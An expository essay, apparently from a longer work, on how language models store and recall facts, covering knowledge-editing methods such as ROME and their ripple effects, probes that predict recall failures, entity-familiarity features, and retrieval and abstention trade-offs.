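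Sun, Huang and colleagues (*Bridging the Language Gap*, AAAI-26) attribute failed recall to attention heads that retrieve the wrong information. They studied questions that take two or more steps, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so their results may not apply to recalling a single fact, such as which country Ottawa is in. When asked for the capital of the country of the American actress Anna Faris, the model answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian. The attention head that attended to information about America in the English run attended to information about Canada in the Italian one. When the researchers strengthened the neurons for America and reversed those for Canada, the model answered "Washington" in Italian too.

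The Italian answer contains a second mistake. After wrongly settling on Canada, the model named Toronto, the country's best-known city, instead of Ottawa, its capital. This is only one example, but it is the error we would expect from the work on overshadowing.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge and lacks only access to it, but their results support a weaker claim. The model answered 23% of their test questions correctly in English and 15% on average across eight languages. Retraining the 40 most important attention heads on Japanese examples raised the average to 18.6%, with gains in all eight languages. Better routing evidently helps, but the model still failed on most questions, and in some of those cases the fact may well be missing.

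### Different neurons for different wordings

Rewording a question within one language could also change which neurons a model uses to recall a fact. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that this happens for a large number of facts, although many researchers have assumed that each fact depends on a fixed set of neurons however the question is worded. It proposes query localisation, in which the neurons depend on the question as well as the fact, and the model selects among them as it processes the prompt. A fact-erasing method based on this idea did 8% and 9% better than two earlier methods on a Llama 3 model.

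If this is right, a model could use partly separate neurons to complete "Which country is Ottawa in?" and "Ottawa is a city in", and training could strengthen one set without strengthening the other. That would fit what Jang and colleagues found in their small model, which could complete a sentence about a fictional capital but couldn't complete a list entry.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in 104 statistical tests across 13 models. The tests compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more conversational ones. The models were mostly far larger than Pythia-410M and had probably trained on the same facts in many wordings. Both versions were also complete questions, which differ from each other much less than a sentence differs from a list entry. And the tests compared overall scores, so a model could have failed on different facts in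 each wording and still scored the same.

Query localisation also makes it harder to say whether a failed fact is missing or unreachable. If a model uses one set of neurons to complete a sentence about Ottawa and another to answer a question about it, the link to Canada can be stored in the first set but not the second. Calderon and colleagues would count this as a recall failure, since the model can reproduce the fact in one context. But part of what the model needs to answer the user's question was never stored.

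## If one fact is corrected, do related facts follow?

Researchers can also edit a model's weights to study how it stores facts. They change its answer about one subject and check which other answers change. If the model stores Ottawa's country as a separate entry, a researcher can correct it without affecting the answer about Paris. But if one shared operation produces both answers, changing that operation to correct the answer about Ottawa could also change the answer about Paris.

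### Rewriting one entry

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presented it alongside causal tracing. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as an associative memory, like the one in the earlier example of Ottawa and Washington. The key is the activations of the layer's neurons at the subject's last token. W turns this key into a value, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

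Suppose a researcher wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The first step is to run the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "The Eiffel Tower" and average the activations at the last token. This gives the key, k₁. The second step is to search for a value, v₁, that makes the model predict "Rome" when the layer outputs it at that token. The search also penalises any change in what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The third step replaces W with a new matrix:

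W′ = W + (v₁ − W k₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it limits the damage to other stored associations. With the new matrix, the key for the Eiffel Tower produces exactly v₁. For another subject with the key k₂, the layer's output changes by this much:

change = (v₁ − W k₁) × (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for a subject whose key doesn't overlap with the tower's. The part in brackets is the same for every subject, so the edit can only move other subjects along the line that takes the tower from Paris to Rome.

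### Moving the Eiffel Tower

If the tower really moved, many other facts would change too, but the Louvre would still be in Paris. The table compares what should happen with what edited GPT models did. The examples about Berlin and nearby sights come from Meng and colleagues' project page, and those about sights in Rome and Paris come from *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that tested ROME mostly on GPT-2.

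| Prompt about | Correct after the move | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| The tower's city, in new wording | Rome | Rome |
| Travelling to the tower from Berlin | A trip to Rome | A trip to Rome |
| Sights near the tower | Places in Rome | Places in Rome |
| Sights in Rome | Include the tower | The Colosseum, as before |
| Sights in Paris | Leave out the tower | Still include the tower |
| The city of another Paris attraction | Paris | Usually Paris |

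The edit works only when the prompt names the tower, because only the name produces the key k₁. The LessWrong post gives a similar example about the French actress Danielle Darrieux. After an edit changed her mother tongue to English in GPT-2, the model still output "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

Meng and colleagues also note that each direction of a fact needs its own edit, which fits the reversal curse. An edit to "Ottawa is in" would probably not stop a model from answering "Toronto" to "The capital of Canada is", since that prompt doesn't mention Ottawa.

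The edit can also affect questions unrelated to the subject's location. The post describes a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", it continued with "Rome". The edit had added Rome to the vector at "Louvre", and attention heads apparently carried it to the end of the prompt.

### Editing where the fact isn't

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to identify the middle MLP layers as the place to edit. Edits to those layers worked best, which they took as confirmation that the layers store facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether, for individual facts, the layers identified by causal tracing are the ones where edits work best.

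Researchers traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. Many seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods usually change. The researchers then used ROME, an editing method, to change the facts at different layers. Edits at layer 6, the usual choice, achieved on average 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The average was above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last.

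Edits at layer 6 did not work best for the facts that tracing located there, as they should have if a fact were easiest to change where the model stores it. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at that layer and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

One weakness of this test is that nearly all the edits succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, with four editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

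An edit can change a model's answer even at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because layers add their outputs to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 17 adds 4 to the logit of "Paris", and an edit makes layer 6 add 9 to the logit of "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", but layer 17 still adds 4 to the logit of "Paris", so the edit has overridden the old fact without removing it. A single strong edit can therefore override a fact even though Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to break a fact.

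A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer stored it. Tracing may still show where the information is during a run. Hase and colleagues credit it with identifying the subject's last token as important, and ROME works best at that token on average.

### Which consequences carry over

When one fact about the world changes, others usually change with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They tested three editing methods, including ROME, on models with up to 20 billion weights. They counted only successful edits and only test questions whose original answers the model had known.

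The table illustrates five of their six kinds of test with an invented edit that moves Ottawa from Canada to Norway. The last column gives ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2 in their experiments.

| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer | ROME on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which continent is Ottawa in? | Europe | 26.5% |
| Combination with a fact about the new answer | What is the currency of Ottawa's country? | Krone | 37.9% |
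| Combination with a fact about another subject | Which country is Dan Aykroyd's birthplace in? | Norway | 37.7% |
| Another name for the subject | Which country is Bytown in? | Norway | At least 86.8% |
| Other facts about the subject | Which river is Ottawa on? | Ottawa River | 37.6% |

The sixth test applies to relations with several answers. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should still name his sister.

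The methods averaged between 38% and 66% across the models. The last row of the table is the most worrying, because nothing about the river should have changed. GPT-2 recalled these other facts correctly before the edit but got more than 60% of them wrong afterwards.

Edits to popular subjects carried over to related facts especially badly. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on a popular subject. In a sample of failures they read, at least 68% in every setting were new errors or non-answers such as "unknown", and in the rest the model gave its old answer.

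Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. When the prompt gave the fact in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", a Llama model with 7 billion weights scored 29 points higher on average than when ROME edited its weights. This is likely because a statement in the prompt passes through all the model's layers, so the model can combine it with what it has stored. ROME changes only what one layer adds at the subject's name.

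Comparing ripple scores between methods requires care because each method succeeds on a different set of edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns about this in tests on models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Of 100 edits, between 18 and 99 succeeded, depending on the condition. Only eight or nine could be used to compare logical generalisation like for like, and the scores on those were identical.

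### Newer methods, similar damage

Editing methods have improved since ROME, but they still often get related facts wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested five methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). On average, the edited model gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but it went from right to wrong on 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same.

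AlphaEdit, one of the five, allows only changes that have no effect on a sample of stored keys, yet it had the highest damage rate, at 71.2%. Ottawa's country and river share the key for "Ottawa", so protecting the keys of other cities can't stop an edit to one fact from affecting the other.

Facts that should have stayed the same were damaged more when their keys were closer to the edited fact's key, as the ROME formula would predict. For facts that should have changed, moderately close keys helped, but very close keys could make the results worse if the facts needed different new answers. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't vary the distances. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) also attributes unwanted changes mainly to closeness inside the model, which may not match what people consider related.

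Huang and colleagues then proposed a method that chooses the new values for a fact and its neighbours together, and rejects edits that look risky. On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, it scored 72.4% for preserving other facts about the edited subject. ROME scored 36.1%, and the best of the other methods scored 58.7%. The researchers applied hundreds of edits in sequence and gave every method the related facts to edit as well, so these scores can't be compared directly with those of Cohen and colleagues.

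Even the edit itself may succeed less often than early tests suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that, on a chat version of Llama 2, ROME's success rate on a set of questions fell from 95.5% under the usual test to 58.5% under conditions closer to real use.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) tested nine model-editing methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. After an edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They tended to answer "English" even when the edit itself was worded "is not English". All nine methods did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false.

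Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits mostly link the name to the answer and largely ignore the words in between. That is plausible because these methods change the vector at "Darrieux", which can't depend on the "is not" that follows. But unedited language models also struggle with "not", as the experiment with Copperton showed, so editing may not be the only cause.

All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 8 billion weights. Edits might carry over to related facts better in larger models, as they did in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, but these results don't establish that.

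### Would fixing Ottawa fix Canberra?

A precise correction to the model's fact about Ottawa should leave its fact about Paris unchanged, and there is no reason to expect it to fix an error about Canberra. The associative memory described earlier shows why. It wrongly placed Ottawa in the United States, with a score of 0.3 against 0.2 for Canada. If a researcher uses the ROME formula, with C left out for simplicity, to set Ottawa's scores to 1 for Canada and 0 for the United States, the edit adds 0.8 to Ottawa's score for Canada and subtracts 0.3 from its score for the United States.

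Paris's key has no overlap with Ottawa's, so nothing changes for Paris. Washington's key has an overlap of 0.3 with Ottawa's, so Washington gets 30% of the change. Its score for the United States drops from 1.0 to 0.91 and its score for Canada rises from 0.06 to 0.30, so the model still answers correctly.

If the memory also places Canberra in New Zealand, correcting Ottawa won't fix that error. The edit has no effect on Canberra if the two cities' keys don't overlap, and if they do, it shifts Canberra's answer toward Canada rather than Australia. The edit is most likely to help with facts about other Canadian cities with similar keys, such as Toronto.

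Meng and colleagues' measurements support the claim about Paris. For each edit in their main test, they also tested facts with the same original answer, such as the locations of other attractions in Paris. Before editing, GPT-2 XL ranked the right answer above the one they planned to insert for 78.1% of these facts. After a ROME edit, it did so for 75.4%. Ordinary training on the new fact, limited to one layer, lowered the figure to 40.4%.

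But small losses can accumulate over many edits. After 2,000 edit requests to Llama 3 8B, Huang and colleagues found that ROME scored only 45.4% on neighbouring facts, compared with 65.6% for AlphaEdit and 76.6% for their own method.

An edit to the shared part of recall would affect far more cities. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) describes a version of ROME whose key represents the relation instead of the subject. The key for "is in" would be similar for every city. If the keys in "Ottawa is in" and "Paris is in" had an overlap of 0.9, the edit would push Paris towards Canada 90% as strongly as Ottawa. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) reports that editing at the relation's last token also changed answers about other subjects, so its method adds a constraint to limit the edit to one subject.

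*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) takes a similar precaution. It updates a fact by changing about four neurons, after excluding any shared by at least 10% of the facts with the same relation.

A researcher could instead change how the shared operation uses each city's vector. In the earlier invented example, the operation calculated Canada's lead over the United States as 3x − 2y, which gave −0.2 for Ottawa. The table shows the results of changing the formula to 3x − y.

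| City | Vector (x, y) | Lead before | Lead after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | (0.6, 1.0) | −0.2 | 0.8 | Repaired |
| Windsor, Ontario | (0.5, 0.9) | −0.3 | 0.6 | Repaired |
| Toronto | (2.0, 0.5) | 5.0 | 5.5 | Still right |
| Detroit | (0.5, 1.2) | −0.9 | 0.3 | Broken |

The edit corrects the model's answer for Windsor, even though Windsor wasn't mentioned, but it also makes the model wrongly place Detroit in Canada. It doesn't correct the answer for Canberra, because the comparison between Australia and New Zealand uses different numbers.

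One repair could fix both Ottawa and Canberra if the model got them wrong for the same reason, such as handling a particular wording badly. The varied wordings in Jang and colleagues' experiment had this kind of effect. But if the model gets Paris right with the same wording, the wording alone can't explain why it gets Ottawa wrong.

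## Can anyone tell in advance which facts will fail?

People who rely on a model usually need a warning before it gives a wrong answer, and often their only evidence is how it did on other questions.

Suppose a test of city locations contains equal numbers of famous and obscure cities, and the model gets 99% of the famous ones right and 60% of the obscure ones. Its average is 79.5%. A user who relies on that average when asking about obscure cities will expect about one answer in five to be wrong, when two in five are.

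The average also depends on the mix of questions. If nine tenths of them were about famous cities, the same model would score 95.1%, and if nine tenths were about obscure ones, it would score 63.9%. A thousand right answers about places like Paris would make the estimate for famous cities very precise but leave the estimate for obscure ones at 60%.

A model may also recall a fact but be unable to build on it in a given task. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls such a fact inert. The researchers taught eleven open models new labels that depended on facts the models already had, across 70 relations, then tested them on subjects left out of the training. For instance, a model might learn one label for Toronto and Montreal and another for Lyon and Nice. If it builds on the cities' locations, it should give Ottawa the same label as Toronto. How well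 a linear probe could extract the facts from the subjects' vectors before fine-tuning predicted success better than how well the model recalled them.

### What a useful test needs

A useful test has to sample subjects at every level of popularity and report a score for each. It also needs enough facts at each level to make the scores precise. If a model gets 60% of 100 sampled facts right, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Halving that margin takes nearly 400 facts per level.

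The test should ask each question several times, because two models with the same score can differ in how consistent they are. Suppose two models each score 60% on 100 obscure cities. One always gets the same 60 right, while the other has a 60% chance on every city. If we ask everything twice, the consistent model is right both times for 60 cities. The erratic one is right both times for only 36 on average (0.6 × 0.6 × 100), and for another 48 it gives one right answer and one wrong one. A user can therefore catch some of the erratic model's errors by asking again, but the consistent model will repeat its errors.

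For a similar reason, the test needs several wordings of each question. With only one, Jang and colleagues' small model could have received nearly any score, depending on the wording. The test should also ask for each fact in reverse if the reverse question has only one right answer, as it does for capitals.

With ten levels of popularity, 100 facts per level, two directions, three wordings and five repetitions, the test requires 30,000 answers. Repeating and rewording the questions barely reduces the margin of error, because it adds no new facts.

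A test should also count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which names models recognise, found that one group of models often said they didn't know, while another always produced a confident biography. A model that gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones is more dangerous to rely on than one that gives 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 refusals, though both have an accuracy of 60%.

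Even a very good test of this kind gives only a rate for each group. A user can't learn from it whether a city outside the sample is among the 40% that the model gets wrong.

### Estimating knowledge from a name

Researchers with access to a model's vectors can make a more specific prediction. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, estimated how well a model would answer questions about a subject without asking any of them. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the subject's name. They then took the vectors at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model, and combined them into one vector, z. A probe turned this into a score:

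score = σ(θ · z)

The list of weights θ comes from training on other subjects, and σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score is the probe's estimate of the share of questions about the subject that the model will get right.

Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with about five questions each, and kept a fifth of the subjects for testing. In six models with up to 13 billion weights, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.68. Popularity, measured by visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, had a correlation of at most 0.32. This comparison probably understates popularity's predictive value a little, because a few pages get an enormous number of visits and a straight-line correlation handles such data badly. When they used logarithms, the probe still did better, but in one experiment on biographies its lead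 was only 0.66 to 0.65.

Training Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects raised the probe's scores for those subjects, while the scores for others tended to fall. So the probe seems to detect something about what the model has stored, beyond how famous the name is.

A correlation of 0.68 still leaves more than half of the variation between subjects unexplained, and the probe gives only one score per subject. Pythia-12B correctly answered two thirds of 12 questions about George Washington, but that score couldn't have predicted which ones. Likewise, Ottawa would get the same score whether the question was about its country or its river.

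A probe that uses the whole question could tell these apart. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right, using the model's vectors after it had processed the question but before it had generated any of the answer. They tested three families of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Probes trained on general trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions, and they predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. The probes did much worse on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

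For parallel facts, we want to know whether such a probe works on a relation absent from its training. Success on a new collection of questions is encouraging, but that collection may cover the same relations as the training questions, such as capitals and birthplaces. The probe might also have learned which questions are hard for models in general, rather than what this model has stored. A good control, used in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), is to also train probes on one model's vectors to predict another model's errors. If these did as well as the original probe, that probe would be measuring the difficulty of the question.

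### When the name is familiar

Models seem to have internal features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones without a probe. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for these features in Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and the network's output shows how active it is.

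They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded everything in between. They then scored each feature like this:

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

To find features that detect unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They kept the features with the highest minimum score across the four types, so that a feature active only on famous athletes would not qualify. One resulting feature was active on "San Francisco" and "Michael Jordan", and another on the made-up city "Anthon" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

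Next, they tested whether these features affected what the chat version of the model did. They added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the vector x at the entity's name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message:

x′ = x + α d

With the feature for unknown entities, the smallest model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also be made to decline a question about a famous basketball player. With the feature for known entities, it declined slightly less often, and it invented an answer to a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, which it would normally have declined. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

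The additions were about twice as large as the vectors, so they show that the features can control the answer but not that the model normally relies on them. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examines these features with that distinction in mind. Ferrando and colleagues also have some evidence that the model does rely on them. When they changed the weights so that no part of the model could write in the direction for unknown entities, refusals became much rarer.

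The features also affected recall. In the middle and upper layers, the attention heads that extract attributes attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the feature for unknown entities reduced this attention even when the entity was known. If a model misclassified Ottawa as unknown, it might fail to extract "Canada" even if the vector at "Ottawa" contained it. The experiments don't show how often this happens without an intervention.

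### A default of not answering

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in their Dallas study. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. The researchers labelled some of the features behind this reply "can't answer". These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

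The researchers tested this by activating and suppressing features. Activating the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them for Michael Jordan sometimes made it produce words like "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong. As in the Dallas study, the features come from an imperfect imitation of the MLP layers, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

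Confident errors may arise when a familiar name suppresses the model's "can't answer" response even though the model can't retrieve the fact. Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he didn't write. Asked for a paper by a less famous researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name one. Some of the features for known names and answers were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model also declined to name a paper by him.

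The following invented example reduces the circuit to one formula. The model answers if its best country scores higher than "can't answer", whose score depends only on the name:

"can't answer" = 4 − 3 × familiarity

| City | Familiarity | "Can't answer" | Best country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.0 | 1.0 | France: 9.0 | Right |
| Ottawa | 0.9 | 1.3 | America: 2.8 (Canada: 2.5) | Wrong, without any warning |
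| A real but obscure town | 0.2 | 3.4 | The right country: 3.0 | Declines, but would have been right |
| A made-up town | 0 | 4.0 | America: 2.0 | Declines |

The model answers "America" for Ottawa with a score that would have been too low to produce an answer for the obscure town. Because the name Ottawa is familiar, the threshold is lower for any answer about it, right or wrong.

Something similar seems to happen with the Eiffel Tower in the smallest Gemma 2 model. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that when the prompt is in Arabic, the model confidently places the tower in Dubai, even though the name is familiar.

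Small models may be especially prone to this, because they learn to recognise names before they can answer questions about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, found signs of recognition even in small models, but factual reliability only in larger ones. The recognition signal also gave similar scores to obscure real entities and invented ones, because it measures familiarity rather than existence.

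### Confidence and truth

Asking a model how sure it is may be a better way to predict what it will do than whether it is right. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered questions, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness. The probabilities of the answer's tokens, after adjustment, did track correctness. In related work by Miao and Ungar, the direction that a probe used to predict accuracy was nearly at right angles to the direction behind stated confidence, so one gives almost no information about the other.

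Token probabilities work well for detecting some factual errors. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compared ways of choosing the right answer from several candidates. Picking the answer with the most probable tokens was the weakest method on reasoning problems, averaging 55.1 against 73.1 for the best method. The order was reversed on FACTOR, a test whose wrong options change a single fact in an otherwise fluent text. The researchers point out that the true version in such a test is nearly always the likely one. But if a model assigns "Toronto" a higher probability than "Ottawa" as the capital of Canada, picking the more probable answer will select the error.

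Probes on internal vectors have trouble with the same kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides wrong answers into two types. In some, the answer has no strong link to the subject, as when a model guesses a country for an unfamiliar town. In others, the model has learned a strong but misleading association, such as Canada with Toronto. The model produces the second type through much the same internal process as correct recall, and the vectors look similar. The paper concludes that internal signals mainly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

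Earlier results on errors about facts a model had learned were more encouraging. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) reported that the right answer reached the top rank in the intermediate layers in 30% of cases when the model's final answer was wrong and 78% when it was right. A classifier based on how the output token's score changed from layer to layer detected errors with 88% success. The two studies' results may differ because they sorted errors differently. A detector can score well overall and still miss the errors that come from strong associations.

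A single feature predicts wrong answers less well than a trained classifier. In a small chat version of Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed or unexplained things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. If we take one right and one wrong answer at random, the feature is more active for the wrong one about 73% of the time. This is better than the 50% expected by chance, but too unreliable for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

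Probes can also fail when the statement changes form. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements. A probe trained on simple facts also worked on other statements that only required recalling facts, but it did much worse on most statements that required counting them. For example, it might work on "Ottawa is in Canada" and fail on "Two of the cities Ottawa, Lyon and Toronto are in Canada". The models' vectors did contain information about whether some of the counting statements were true, but not in the direction the probe had learned.

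### Knowing that bananas are yellow

A model may use different parts to judge a statement than to produce it. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Claude uses different, unconnected mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. The Decoder was summarising a January 2026 MIT Technology Review article that quoted Josh Batson of Anthropic on this point.

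The primary source for this finding is *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes or no when asked whether a banana is yellow, or whether it is red. Its method explains why an attention head attends where it does, which the graphs in the Dallas studies couldn't show. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

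Instead, the researchers found two sets of attention heads that check whether the words fit together. One set attends from the colour back to "banana" when the colour fits, which leads to "Yes", and the other does so when the colour doesn't fit, which leads to "No". When the researchers weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the vectors that determine where these heads attend, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

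Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary, and it is narrower than The Decoder's summary. They argue that models use distinct mechanisms to check an answer and to compute one, but they don't show that the two are unconnected. The heads that check the colour use information from the vector at "banana", and a model that recalls the colour would probably use that vector too. If training had stored little about bananas there, both mechanisms could fail together.

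If models handle cities the way they handle bananas, an attention head could detect that "Canada" fits "Ottawa" even when the model can't retrieve "Canada" by itself. This would help explain why Davidson and colleagues' models could verify facts before they could generate them. Asking a model to check its own answer would also be worthwhile, because the check would be partly independent of the recall.

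As an example with invented numbers, suppose such a check is applied to 100 answers about the obscure cities, 60 of them right. If the model confirms 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, 54 right and 12 wrong answers remain. Accuracy rises from 60% to 82%, but six right answers are discarded. The check may also work less well where the model makes more errors, which is where users need it most. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models detected a larger share of false statements where they got more of the facts right.

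### Looking it up, thinking or not answering

The most direct safeguard is retrieval, in which software finds a relevant document and adds it to the prompt. The model can then copy "Canada" from the text instead of recalling it. This helps with facts the model never stored as well as those it stored but can't recall. But the document may be wrong, out of date or about a different Ottawa, such as the one in Kansas. In the tests with false capitals, some models nearly always repeated a false statement from the prompt, while others often ignored it. A model can therefore make errors by copying a wrong document or by ignoring a correct one.

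Looking up everything also takes time and money, so developers may want to do it only when recall is likely to fail. Gottesman and Geva suggest using their probe to decide when to look something up. A probe on the whole question would work better, because a model may need a document for Ottawa's population but not for its country. Neither probe would reliably detect when a model strongly associates a subject with the wrong answer. When an error would have serious consequences, looking up the answer is safer even if the model seems sure.

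Thinking before answering helps mainly with facts the model has stored. Developers could use the same kind of probe to decide when the extra computation is worthwhile.

A model can also decline to answer. Whether it should depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, then answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right, p, satisfies

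p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, so it should answer questions about both famous and obscure cities. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 75%, and a model that can use only the average accuracy for each group should decline all questions about obscure cities. For every 100 questions it declined, it would avoid 40 errors but withhold 60 right answers. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer would be 99%.

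*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that abstaining when a name is unfamiliar withholds more answers about little-known entities. To keep more of the 60 right answers, the model would need a separate estimate for each fact. The same study found that changing a model's internal vectors can suppress refusals as easily as it can cause them, so anyone able to modify an open model can remove this safeguard.
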